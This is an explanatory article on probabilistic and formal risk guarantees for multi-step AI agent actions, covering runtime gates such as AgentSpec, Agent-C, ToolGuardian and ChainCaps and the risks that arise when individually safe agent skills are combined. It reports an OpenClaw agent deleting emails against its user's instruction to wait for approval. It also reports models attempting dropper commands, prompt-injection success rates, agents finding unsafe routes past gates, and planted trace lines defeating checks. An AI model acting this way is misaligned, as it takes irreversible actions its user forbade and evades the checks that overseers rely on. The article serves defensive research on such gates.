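# Quantitative risk guarantees for multi-step actions of AI agents

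## What a risk guarantee says, and how risk adds up over steps

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions like opening files, calling other programs, sending messages, and moving money. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, so developers often add software that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks those that break a rule. A quantitative risk guarantee for such a system is a statement that, under stated assumptions, a specified harm has at most a specified probability. The statement is fairly simple for one action, but for a plan of many actions it depends on how failures at different steps are related, which developers seldom measure.

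One example of an AI agent is an office assistant that reads a user's files, answers email and pays bills. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses much the same example, with three rules. The assistant must not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day, or send anything after the user has revoked access. To pay an invoice, the assistant might search the inbox, open the invoice, look up the supplier's bank details, transfer the money and send a confirmation. Each of these five operations is an action, or step. The trace is the ordered record of the actions so far and their results, an episode is one complete run, and the horizon H is the maximum number of steps an episode may take.

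A policy is a rule that separates allowed traces from forbidden ones. Whether an action is allowed often depends on earlier actions. For example, if payments to a supplier are capped at €500, a €100 transfer may be allowed at nine in the morning but forbidden at noon, after €450 has gone to that supplier. Runtime enforcement means checking each proposed action before it takes effect, and blocking or changing it if it would break the policy. The component that decides is called the gate.

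### Binary and quantitative guarantees

For the transfer cap, a gate can give a binary guarantee, meaning that a violation cannot happen if the stated assumptions hold. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, adds the proposed amount, and blocks the transfer if the sum exceeds the cap. Ray proves that a gate of this kind enforces the policy on every possible sequence of proposals, including hostile ones. The proof assumes that a trusted clock assigns each transfer to a day and that the gate sees every transfer. If the assistant found a second route to the bank, its transfers could exceed the cap even though the theorem would still be true.

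Personal data is harder to check for because whether an email contains any depends on the email's meaning. The gate therefore has to rely on a judge, a classifier that makes mistakes. A miss is a violation that the gate allows, and a false block is a permitted action that it stops. Once misses are possible, a developer can offer at most a quantitative guarantee, which is a ceiling on the probability of a violation. A gate that blocks everything has a ceiling of zero, so a figure for misses means little without one for false blocks.

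Such a guarantee needs to state its confidence level, the maximum failure rate, the task and its length, the harm, and the assumptions. For the assistant, it might read: with 95% confidence, the assistant will send personal data to an unapproved address in at most 1% of invoice-handling episodes of up to 20 steps, provided that incoming mail resembles the mail in the tests and nobody is trying to fool the judge.

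The harmful event must be defined precisely enough that two people reading the same trace would agree on whether it happened, for example as "sends personal data to an unapproved address" rather than "acts unsafely". *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to audit agent runs for unsafe actions, and the models disagreed enough that the paper gives the prevalence as a range.

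The population of runs matters because an agent can be reliable on one population and dangerous on another. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest deletions in her inbox but do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to her posts, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its working memory mid-run, and it lost the instruction to wait. It then trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Even an accurate failure rate measured on the test inbox could have had no bearing on the real one.

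Run lengths vary a good deal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, which found that 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The runs that Rahman and colleagues studied averaged 28 steps in software engineering and 33 in computer use, and some reached 200. Retries after errors can also stretch a 20-step task to 80 steps, so a guarantee for 20 steps has to specify what happens at step 21.

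Ray asks developers to report their assumptions, including where the calibration data came from, how much tampering the judge can withstand, and whether the agent detects when the gate blocks it.

A guarantee needs a confidence level because testers estimate the violation rate from a sample. A tester who sees no violations in 299 independent episodes can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, because a true rate of 1% would give less than a 5% chance of seeing none (0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495). With one violation in the 299 episodes, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) points out that a calibration guarantee may concern the average over all the systems that the calibration procedure could have produced, and the system in use may be worse than that average.

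A quantitative guarantee limits residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. If the assistant proposes a leak at 5% of its steps and the gate misses one leak in five, the residual risk is 1% per step. The EU AI Act's risk-management rule, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires that the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk of a high-risk system both be acceptable. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rule applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

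Current tools are weakest at extending a guarantee from one part of a multi-step action to the whole. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates runtime monitors as the most practical safeguards it covers, but finds that their guarantees reach only one step or a short horizon. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that such tools constrain a single agent or tool boundary and do not track the residual risk along the path.

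### Twenty steps at one percent

A chain of 20 steps, each with a 1% chance of an undetected violation, shows how risk accumulates. Let Eᵢ be the event that step i commits a violation that the gate misses. The chain's total risk is the probability that at least one of the events E₁ to E₂₀ occurs.

Suppose a developer knows only that each step fails in 1% of cases, averaged over all runs. A limit on such an average is called a marginal bound. In 1,000 episodes of 20 steps, each step then fails in ten episodes. If the same ten episodes fail every time, 1% of episodes contain a violation. If no episode fails twice, the 200 failures fall in 200 different episodes, and 20% contain a violation. Rates in between are also possible, and the developer can't tell from the marginal rates which case holds.

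The upper end is the union bound:

P(E₁ or E₂ or … or E₂₀) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂) + … + P(E₂₀) ≤ 20 × 1% = 20%.

This worst-case limit requires no assumption about how the failures are related, and *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that no tighter limit follows from the marginal rates alone. Similar limits exist for other logical combinations, such as two events both happening. The total number of violations is 200 in both cases. Someone who counts leaked emails can therefore ignore the dependence between steps, but it changes the risk by a factor of twenty for someone who would be ruined by a single leak.

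If each of the 20 steps independently has a 1% chance of failing, all 20 succeed with probability 0.99²⁰ = 0.818. The risk that at least one fails is therefore 18.2%, which is near the top of the range.

| Steps at 1% each | All failures coincide | Independent failures | Failures never coincide (union bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 20 | 1% | 18.2% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 100% |

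Real failures often overlap more than they would if they were independent. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, is an example, although it involves repeated attacks rather than the steps of a plan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within fifteen. If the attempts were independent, the rate within fifteen would be about 38%, and the union bound allows up to 46.5%. Presumably some attack scenarios succeed repeatedly while many never do. For long agent runs, the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) likewise treats independent compounding as a null model that the evidence has not confirmed, and describes a split between runs that go well and runs that go badly wrong.

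Assuming that steps fail independently can underestimate the risk of a chain, even when their failures are positively correlated. Li constructs two three-step chains in which every step fails half the time and every pair of steps has the same slightly positive correlation. The risk of at least one failure is 73% in one chain and 96% in the other, while assuming independence gives 87.5% for both. So even a developer who has measured every pairwise correlation cannot in general compute the risk of a chain of three or more steps.

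A conditional bound removes the need to know any of this. It limits a step's failure rate whatever happened in the earlier steps. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of a clean episode is

The probability of no failure in all 20 steps is P(no failure at step 1) × P(no failure at step 2, given none at step 1) × … × P(no failure at step 20, given none before).

If every conditional failure rate is at most 1%, every factor is at least 0.99, so the product is at least 0.818 and the risk is at most 18.2%. This matches the figure for independent steps, but the derivation does not assume independence. Li proves the general form, in which step k has its own limit αₖ and the chain's risk is at most 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_H).

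The conditional bound rules out the 20% case. If no episode fails twice, 190 of the 1,000 episodes have already failed before step 20, so that step's ten failures all come from the remaining 810. The failure rate among those 810 is 10/810, or 1.23%, which exceeds the 1% limit. The definition is slightly stricter than the proof requires, since the proof only needs the rate to stay below 1% on average over the episodes that have not yet failed.

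Moving from 20% to 18.2% is a modest gain. The gain grows with the length of the chain, as the last row of the table shows, and nearly disappears when the permitted risk is small. To keep the total risk over 20 steps to 1%, the union bound allows 0.05% per step and the conditional version allows 0.0502%. A conditional bound is more useful for what it implies about a run in progress. A marginal rate of 1% is compatible with a rate of 0.2% in 98 runs out of 100 and 40% in the other two, so the average is a poor guide to the risk in those two runs.

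All of these figures are calculated on the assumption that a violation is final. That assumption fits a leaked email, but it overstates the risk from ordinary mistakes, which an agent may notice and repair. Wang and colleagues show the difference with a model in which a run without errors has a 3% chance per step of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. Without any repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance per step of recovering, about 60% survive.

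### Where the one percent comes from

Most tests provide only marginal rates. A developer usually collects labelled examples, sets the judge's threshold so that the judge misses few of them, and infers that it will miss a similar share of new examples from the same source. Li notes that this ordinary calibration does not provide conditional rates.

An agent's risk of error can depend heavily on what happened earlier in the run. In the software-engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled step by step, the agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These are task errors, not policy violations, but they show how an average can hide large differences in risk. If we model the software runs as a two-state process that starts in the correct state, the average error rate over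 28 steps is about 4.7% per step, which overstates the risk after a correct step and understates it after a wrong one. Because the errors cluster, about 57% of such runs would contain at least one, compared with 74% if errors were independent and occurred at the same average rate.

It is less clear how much the earlier error causes the later one. Wang and colleagues caution that hard tasks produce both, which would explain part of the jump. But they also cite an experiment in which researchers inserted wrong outputs into a model's history and its later accuracy fell, which task difficulty does not easily explain. The cause is secondary for the risk calculation, because an error rate measured mostly on runs without earlier errors is too low for runs with them.

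A worse problem is that test inputs may differ from those the judge receives mid-plan. The 1% is then not even a correct marginal rate for the deployed chain, so the union bound fails too. Li tested this with network traffic classifiers, each calibrated to return a set of labels that would usually include the right one. On traffic from a different dataset, the sets omitted the right label every time in all 12 combinations tested, even where the classifier's single best guess was still right in 78% of cases. Agents present the same difficulty because many guard models, the classifiers that serve as judges, were trained on single prompts or short conversations. *AgentDoG* (2026) suggests this mismatch as one reason they do poorly on long records of tool use.

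Without assumptions about the distribution of the data, a developer cannot calibrate conditional bounds that hold exactly for each individual input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from this known result. The chain rule needs only an average over the episodes that are still clean at each step, which a tester can estimate from complete, labelled episodes.

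With complete episodes, though, the tester can simply count those that contain a violation. Li recommends this direct audit wherever the joint record of all steps is available. It need not take more data. Showing a 1% limit for whole episodes takes 299 clean episodes, or 5,980 steps at 20 steps each. The union bound would require a limit of 0.05% per step for the same total, and showing that takes about 5,990 clean test cases. Whole episodes also have inputs that arise mid-plan, and they preserve the actual dependence between steps. The tester must run them with the gate switched on, since a block can change what the agent proposes next.

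## AgentSpec: rules that allow or stop a single action

The simplest gates apply rules that a developer wrote in advance. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents AgentSpec, a small programming language for such rules. In tests, its rules stopped most of the unsafe programs a coding agent tried to run and all of the hazards in a set of household tasks. These results are measured rates. Whether a rule can also give a guarantee, and for how many steps, depends on what the policy forbids and what information the gate has about earlier actions.

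### How a rule works

The paper's opening example is an assistant whose user asks it to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and often receives money, but the user may also know a colleague called Bob. This rule makes the assistant ask before it pays anyone outside the family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a proposed transfer. The check is a list of conditions, each a function that returns true or false, and the exclamation mark means "not". If all the conditions are true, the software carries out the response on the enforce line. A transfer to the son therefore goes through without interruption, while a transfer to the colleague waits for the user.

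In LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, the agent runs in a loop where it plans an action, carries it out and reads the result. AgentSpec checks its rules before each action, after each result, and when the agent declares the task finished. Only the check before an action can prevent an irreversible action. The checks add little delay. Evaluating the rules' conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, while a typical run of the coding agent took 25 seconds.

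When an action breaks a rule, AgentSpec can pause and ask the user, end the run, carry out a substitute action that the developer has specified, or tell the language model which rule it broke and ask for a corrected action. A substitute action might be to increase a car's following distance when another vehicle comes within ten metres. These responses offer different degrees of certainty. Ending the run doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Asking the user leaves the decision to a person who may approve a bad transfer. Asking for a corrected action leaves it to the model that proposed the original one, so the gate needs to check the correction too.

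### What the tests measured

For code, Wang, Poskitt and Sun used RedCode-Exec, a collection of 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. They wrote 25 rules from the risk descriptions and gave the agent every instruction. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The abstract gives a higher figure of over 90% of unsafe executions prevented. That fits if one excludes two categories where the agent ran code that, on inspection, lacked the requested flaw. The rules then flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91.5%.

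Acting as the user, the researchers reviewed the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run. About one flag in six was a false alarm, even though every instruction in the collection was meant to be risky. The collection has no ordinary programming tasks, so the test does not measure how often AgentSpec would wrongly block normal work.

The 31 programs that the rules missed matter more for a chain of actions. If an agent ran 20 programs like those tested, and each had an independent 8.5% chance of being missed, the probability of missing at least one would be 83%. But 22 of the 31 were in a single category, side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets through clues such as how long a program takes to run. The rules caught only 3 of the 25 programs in that category and missed none in most others, so the 8.5% average describes few real tasks.

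The household tests used SafeAgentBench, a set of tasks for an agent that controls a robotic arm. Some of the tasks would cause fires, electric shocks or breakages. Without rules, the agent carried out between 0% and 79% of the hazardous tasks in each of the ten categories, and with rules it carried out none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A single rule, which stops the agent from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet, covered 96 of the 250 hazardous cases. In the driving tests, rules adapted from earlier work kept a simulated car within the law in all eight scenarios.

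A perfect score does not rule out failures. 250 hazardous cases without a failure would support an upper limit of 1.2% on the failure rate, and eight driving scenarios would support a limit of 31%, by the same calculation that gives a 1% limit for 299 episodes without a failure. Even those limits assume that the cases are drawn at random from the situations the agent will meet, but the developers designed the rules for the same hazards that appear in the tests.

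Rules can fail badly when applied to tools they were not written for. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) moved AgentSpec rules between assistants for team chat, office work, banking and travel. A rule set caught essentially every attack that produced a forbidden action on the assistant it was written for, but almost none on another assistant, since a rule about the chat program's send function does not apply to the email program's.

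Writing new rules for every set of tools is laborious, so Wang, Poskitt and Sun also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write them. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For household tasks, the paper reports 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. Precision normally means the share of blocked tasks that were hazardous, and recall the share of hazardous tasks that were blocked, so the rules would have missed 29% of the hazards. Elsewhere the paper gives 95.56% as the share of hazardous cases blocked, which would put the miss rate at 4.4%. Anyone using the result in a risk calculation would first have to find out which figure is right.

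The model made some rules too permissive and others too strict. One rule failed to stop a kettle full of wine from being put on the stove, and another banned all pouring, including watering plants. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Language models seem to be generally weak at translating into formal language. On one benchmark in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, only 25% to 34% of their translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning.

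### Which policies a gate can guarantee

If every transfer passes through the gate and the family check is always right, the bank-transfer rule guarantees that no money leaves the family without the user's approval. This guarantee is binary and needs no testing. Its weak point is the family check, and many other useful conditions are harder to get right. One example in the AgentSpec paper detects file deletion by looking for one delete command in the program's text, but a program can delete files in other ways.

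Ray asks which policies a gate could guarantee over a whole run if all its conditions returned correct results. The gate must decide before each proposed action runs, based on that action and the actions that have already taken effect. To enforce a policy, it must prevent every violation, whatever the agent proposes, and never interfere with a run whose proposals all comply, which rules out a gate that blocks everything.

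According to Ray's theorem, a gate can do this for a policy that permits at least one trace if and only if the policy has two properties. Every violation must become impossible to repair at some finite point in the trace, and the gate must be able to recognise that point with the memory and conditions it has. The theorem extends Fred Schneider's 2000 work on monitors for ordinary programs to irreversible actions that carry data, such as names and amounts.

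One half of the proof gives the enforcement method, which is to follow the trace and block any action that would make a violation definite. The other half shows that the gate cannot enforce any other kind of policy. Suppose a policy forbids some endless trace, although every finite beginning of that trace could still turn into a permitted one. The gate then has no grounds to block the next action at any step, so it allows the entire forbidden trace.

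The daily cap of €500 per supplier has both properties. Once €450 has gone out, the gate blocks a further €100 but still allows €50, which brings the total to exactly €500. After that it blocks any further transfer. The total never exceeds the cap because it starts at zero and each step adds either nothing or an amount that the gate has found to fit. If the total is within the cap before a step, it is therefore within the cap afterwards. This holds for any number of transfers.

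The policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" lacks the first property. An assistant that pays and never confirms violates it, but the gate can never detect the violation, because the confirmation might always be the next action. Blocking the payment would interfere with an assistant that was about to confirm, and allowing it sends the money with no guarantee of a confirmation. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem, but a gate that must decide at once cannot do this. Ray shows that letting the gate substitute a different action does not help either.

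Developers can often replace such a policy with one that a gate can enforce. The gate could require the confirmation before the payment, or it could block all other actions after a payment until the payment is confirmed. Under the second rule, an assistant that stopped after paying would still leave the payment unconfirmed.

For long chains, the theorem gives a much stronger guarantee than a low failure rate. A 1% risk per step can add up to 20% over 20 steps. If a gate enforces the policy in Ray's sense, the risk is zero at each step and therefore zero over a chain of any length, regardless of how the steps depend on each other or how the agent reacts to being blocked.

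This holds only if the policy covers the whole trace and the conditions are correct. A rule that caps each transfer at €500 also applies at every step, but it does not limit the day's total. If a condition depends on a fallible judge, as it does for personal data in emails, the theorem no longer applies, and Ray uses statistical limits instead.

AgentSpec can in principle cover the whole trace, because its conditions are ordinary functions that can read the history. But its language has no built-in way to refer to earlier actions, so developers must program the record-keeping themselves. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues object that developers have to write this code anew for each application, and that it is hard to audit or reuse (*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).

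### Agent-C: rules about the order of calls

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a gate called Agent-C with a language for writing rules about the sequence of an agent's actions. One rule lets a shop's customer-service agent open an order only if the agent has successfully looked up the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. The gate reads the order's owner from the shop's own records, since the trace may not contain it. In one test, a customer asked to return a camera and gave an order number. An agent under DynaGuard, a guard that relies on a language model's judgment, opened the order without establishing who the customer was, a call that Agent-C's rule blocks.

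To check a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then looks for a continuation of the trace that would satisfy every rule. If there is none, the call would make a violation unavoidable, which is what Ray's theorem requires a gate to recognise. Agent-C then discards the call and has the model generate another. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call that passes leaves the trace compliant, and that every session that ends normally complies as a whole, assuming that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime.

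Agent-C also accepts rules about what must happen later, such as that the agent must close any file it opens. These rules have the same problem as the unconfirmed payment. While the session continues, the agent could still close the file, so the check passes. If the agent tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the session with an error. The proof covers only sessions that end without an error, so the file may stay open.

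Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and added 34 scenarios in which the user tries to get the agent to break the rules. With Agent-C, all five language models followed the rules in 100% of runs. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 93% of the ordinary shop tasks and 70% of the airline tasks, but in only 24% of the hostile shop scenarios. When Kamath and colleagues wrote the policies as AgentSpec rules, three smaller models complied in 65% to 86% of the ordinary tasks. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because it depends on how much of the history they built into the AgentSpec conditions.

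The 100% compliance rate follows from the proof, so it is mainly evidence that the software works as designed. An agent can also comply with the rules without completing its task. Sonnet 4.5 completed 44% of the airline tasks correctly with Agent-C and 42% without it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes another τ-bench study in which a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but fewer than 5% of tasks were both safe and correct in most settings because the agents found other unsafe routes. Intervening earlier might help. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) contrasts rules like AgentSpec's, which react to violations, with Pro2Guard (also known as ProbGuard), which tries to predict them.

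### Whether the rule and the record are right

Even a proven gate enforces only the formal rule, which may differ from what the developer meant. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The Agent-C version requires the refund to go to the original method or to one whose name contains "gift_card". This condition doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so unless another check blocks it, a refund to a stranger's gift card could go through even though the proof is valid.

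*Sapien* (2026) reduces the danger of forgotten prohibitions by blocking calls by default. The developer describes the permitted sequences of calls, and the gate allows a new call only if the trace so far, with that call added, is the beginning of one of them. Developers can also write conditions in ordinary language for a language model to judge, but a policy with such conditions is only as reliable as the model's answers.

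The gate also needs an accurate record of what has happened. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, and applied five rules of the form "this kind of risky action needs earlier approval". The rules flagged 70% of the successful attacks, but also 29% of the harmless runs overall and 79% of those in banking. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules in effect flagged every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues also tried rules that depend on where information such as a payee came from. An attacker who planted one line in the trace could defeat a simple version of this check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The attack stopped working once the check tied each piece of information to the lookup that produced it.

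Software can help check the gate and the policy before the agent runs. *LEANGUARD* (2026) provides a computer-checked proof that its rule evaluator gives the right answer for every possible history, so programming errors in the evaluator can't cause misses. Checking the policy is harder. Ray proves that no program can decide, for every policy in a sufficiently expressive language, whether the policy forbids anything. A language is expressive enough for this if its rules can both raise and lower two counters. Policies built from caps and revocations avoid the problem because their counters only go up.

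*Tether* (2026) lets developers test a policy against a stated aim, such as keeping a secret inside the system. The policy in its experiments has 24 rules and many exceptions, so it is easy to overlook how they interact. A language model tries to prove that no trace the policy permits can defeat the aim, and a computer checks the proof. The proof is by induction on the trace, as in the spending-cap example, so it covers chains of any length. If the aim does not hold, the model looks for a counterexample, which is a sequence of permitted actions that defeats the aim.

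## Permitted steps that add up to a violation: agent skills and tool chains

A sequence of permitted actions can break a policy even when nobody plans it. Suppose the office assistant may read the salary spreadsheet, which it needs for internal reports, and may send email. A gate that checks one call at a time allows both, so it lets the assistant read the salaries and then email them to a customer. Several research groups have measured how often ordinary agent tools can combine in this way, and some have built gates to prevent it.

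Many of these tools come as skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that equip an agent for a task, such as managing a calendar or posting to a chat service. Users download skills from public registries. A registry may scan each skill separately, but an agent can use everything its user has installed. Spera (2026) proved in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability alone may reach it together if it requires several abilities at once. The proof does not show how common such cases are.

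### Pairs of safe skills

To estimate how common they are, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, built a measurement system called SkillReact. They downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, the agent involved in the Summer Yue inbox incident. They described each skill by which of eight capabilities it has: reading files, writing files, sending data over the network, accepting network connections, reading environment variables, starting programs, using credentials and reading system information.

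SkillReact has ten forbidden patterns, each a combination of two or three capabilities that would make a particular attack possible. The "data exfiltration" pattern combines reading files with sending data over the network. The "dropper" pattern combines using the network, writing files and starting programs, which would let an agent download a program and run it.

Let Cap(A) be the set of capabilities of skill A, and let F be a forbidden pattern. A skill is individually safe if its own set does not contain all of any pattern. Two individually safe skills A and B match the pattern F if

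F ⊆ Cap(A) ∪ Cap(B).

An expense tracker that only reads files is safe on its own, and so is a productivity skill that only sends data. An agent with both can read a file and send its contents elsewhere, which matches the pattern of data exfiltration.

Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched a pattern on their own and 651 were individually safe. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, of which 47,075 (22.25%) matched at least one pattern. Data exfiltration accounted for most of these pairs, since file access and network access are both common.

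The 22.25% is probably far too high, because SkillReact detects capabilities by searching for telltale words and code. For example, the phrase "no API keys needed" can count as a sign that a skill uses credentials. The researchers therefore audited 200 matches, 20 for each pattern. Two language models assessed each match, and a person made the final decision. After weighting the results by how common each pattern is, the researchers estimate that 18.2% of matches are real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

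Estimating the share of pairs that are risky requires another assumption, because one pair can match several patterns. The 47,075 pairs produced 78,878 matches, of which about 14,400 would be real at a rate of 18.2%. If each real match came from a different pair, 6.8% of all safe pairs would be risky. If the share of real risks is the same among pairs as among matches, the figure is 4.05%. It could be lower if the real risks cluster in pairs with many matches.

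The audit is thinnest for data exfiltration, which accounts for 43% of the matches. The auditor examined only 20 of these and confirmed two, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 32%. The auditor also saw the models' outputs first and agreed with them in all 159 cases where both models gave the same answer, so an error that both models made could easily have gone uncorrected.

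### Whether agents attempt the harmful calls

Even a real match only means that an agent could carry out the attack. To find out whether agents would try, Wang, Qian and colleagues gave Claude models a command line, switched off the usual permission requests, and counted the trials in which the model issued a command towards the forbidden goal. They did not test whether the commands would have succeeded, so their results measure attempts, a different kind of evidence from the counts of skills and pairs.

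The models made an attempt in 17 of the 81 trials (21%) that used short descriptions of capabilities. None of these attempts came from the 27 trials in which the harmful request was hidden in other text. The researchers then used the text of real skills in 13 pairs that match the dropper pattern, and asked directly for the download and execution. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an attempt in all 39 trials and issued both commands in 36. In a cleaner rerun with nine trials per model, Haiku 4.5 issued both commands every time, Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

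The attempt rate also depended heavily on how the researchers presented the task. Sonnet 4.6 made the most attempts when it had only short descriptions (10 in 27 trials), but it made none in 80 trials with real skill texts. No single attempt rate can therefore represent a model, let alone all agents.

A control experiment tested whether the combination of skills was responsible. The researchers sent the same dropper request to six models from other companies and changed only the installed skills. These models had no tools, so the researchers counted written responses that complied with the request.

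| Installed skills | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the dropper pair | 11 or 12 of 18, depending on the skill |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The dropper pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often when they had no skills. They were responding to the request itself, and the dangerous pair of skills did not make them more likely to comply. This may not hold for Haiku 4.5, which was not part of the control.

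Combinations matter more when one skill supplies something that the next one needs. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, write the risk of a sequence of skills as

r = a × q,

where a is the probability that the agent follows the sequence and q is the probability that it then causes harm. If an agent follows a sequence in 10% of sessions and half of those end in harm, the risk is 5%. SkillReact's count of matching pairs measures neither factor.

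In one of their tests, a read-only skill finds a target and a second skill can act on it. The rate of harmful outcomes was close to zero when the agent had one skill and 33.6% when it had both. That figure comes from cases built to be harmful in combination, so it isn't an estimate for everyday use. In another test, advice from one skill raised the share of risky requests later approved from 15.7% to 27.0%. The dropper request in SkillReact's control already spelled out the whole attack, so the models needed nothing from the skills. That probably explains why the two studies seem to disagree.

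An outsider can also exploit such a sequence without modifying any skill, by planting text that one skill will read and another will act on. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, looked for cases where one skill's output could become another's input and lead to a forbidden operation. They searched 13,598 skills that had passed ClawHub's review and found 612 such combinations. In tests with three agent frameworks and three models, an average of 79.2% could be exploited. A separate scanner had rated every skill safe in 13.7% of the combinations. The others contained at least one skill without that rating, so stricter checks of single skills might break up many of them, but would also exclude useful skills.

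SkillReact includes an installation check that blocks a new skill if it completes one of the most serious patterns and gives a warning if it completes any other. Ten individually safe skills form 45 pairs. If the skills were selected at random, about ten pairs would match a pattern, but only about two would be real risks at the 4.05% rate, so most of the alarms would be false. A gate that runs during the task can do better because it can check what the agent does with the tools.

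### ToolGuardian: connecting the source to the sink

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a gate whose rules cover combinations of tool calls. A source is a step that brings in sensitive data, and a sink is a step that can send data out or change something outside. The gate blocks a workflow if a source comes before a sink, unless the task explicitly permits that flow.

In their example, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The database tool cannot send anything out and the GitHub tool cannot read the database, so both tools pass inspection. The task permits both the query and the update, so each call also passes. Only the rule about order blocks the workflow, because an update after the query could publish the records.

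The researchers tested the gate on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several steps. With all its rules, it decided every scenario correctly. They then removed the source-to-sink rules from one version of the gate, written as ordinary program code:

| Version | Single calls correct | Workflows correct |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| Without source-to-sink rules | 12 of 12 | 4 of 8 |

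In all four errors, the weakened gate allowed a harmful workflow. A developer who tested only single calls would have measured perfect accuracy for both versions. The experiment is good evidence that single-call tests can miss such a difference, but the full gate's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle new workflows, because the researchers designed the rules and the eight scenarios together.

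The rule also depends only on the order of the calls, not the data they carry. If the agent reads a customer record and then posts an unrelated note on GitHub, the rule blocks the note unless the developer has written an exception. Avoiding this requires tracking which data went into each call.

### ChainCaps: permissions that can only shrink

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches such a record to each piece of data, as a set of permissions that lists where the data may still go. A permission can be narrow, such as sending to one web address or writing to one folder. The paper calls this set a budget, but it is unrelated to a risk budget.

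The software sits between the agent and its tools and applies three rules. When data first enters, it receives the permissions that the developer has set for its source. When a tool t turns inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the output keeps only the permissions that all the inputs share and that the tool is allowed to pass on:

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ).

Here B is a set of permissions, Pass(t) is the set of permissions that tool t may pass on, and ∩ gives the permissions that the sets have in common. Finally, before a call that sends, writes or runs something, the software checks that every piece of data that contributed to the call has the necessary permission.

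Suppose an agent prepares a pay report from the company's salary file and public figures from the web. The developer allows the salaries to appear on the user's screen but not to leave the company, and lets the summarising tool pass on both permissions.

| Step | Data or request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the salary file | Salaries | Permissions: {show} |
| Fetch public pay figures | Web figures | Permissions: {show, send} |
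| Summarise both | Summary | Permissions: {show, send} ∩ {show} ∩ {show, send} = {show} |
| Email the summary outside | Needs "send" | Blocked |
| Show the summary to the user | Needs "show" | Allowed |

If the agent translates the summary, shortens it or merges it with another document, the result still lacks permission to leave. Jiang and colleagues prove this for chains of any length. Each step can only remove permissions, so any permission the final data has must have belonged to every source that contributed to it. If the software allows a call, all of those sources were therefore allowed to go to the call's destination from the start. The theorem does not cover calls authorised as exceptions by a signed, single-use token for one specific request.

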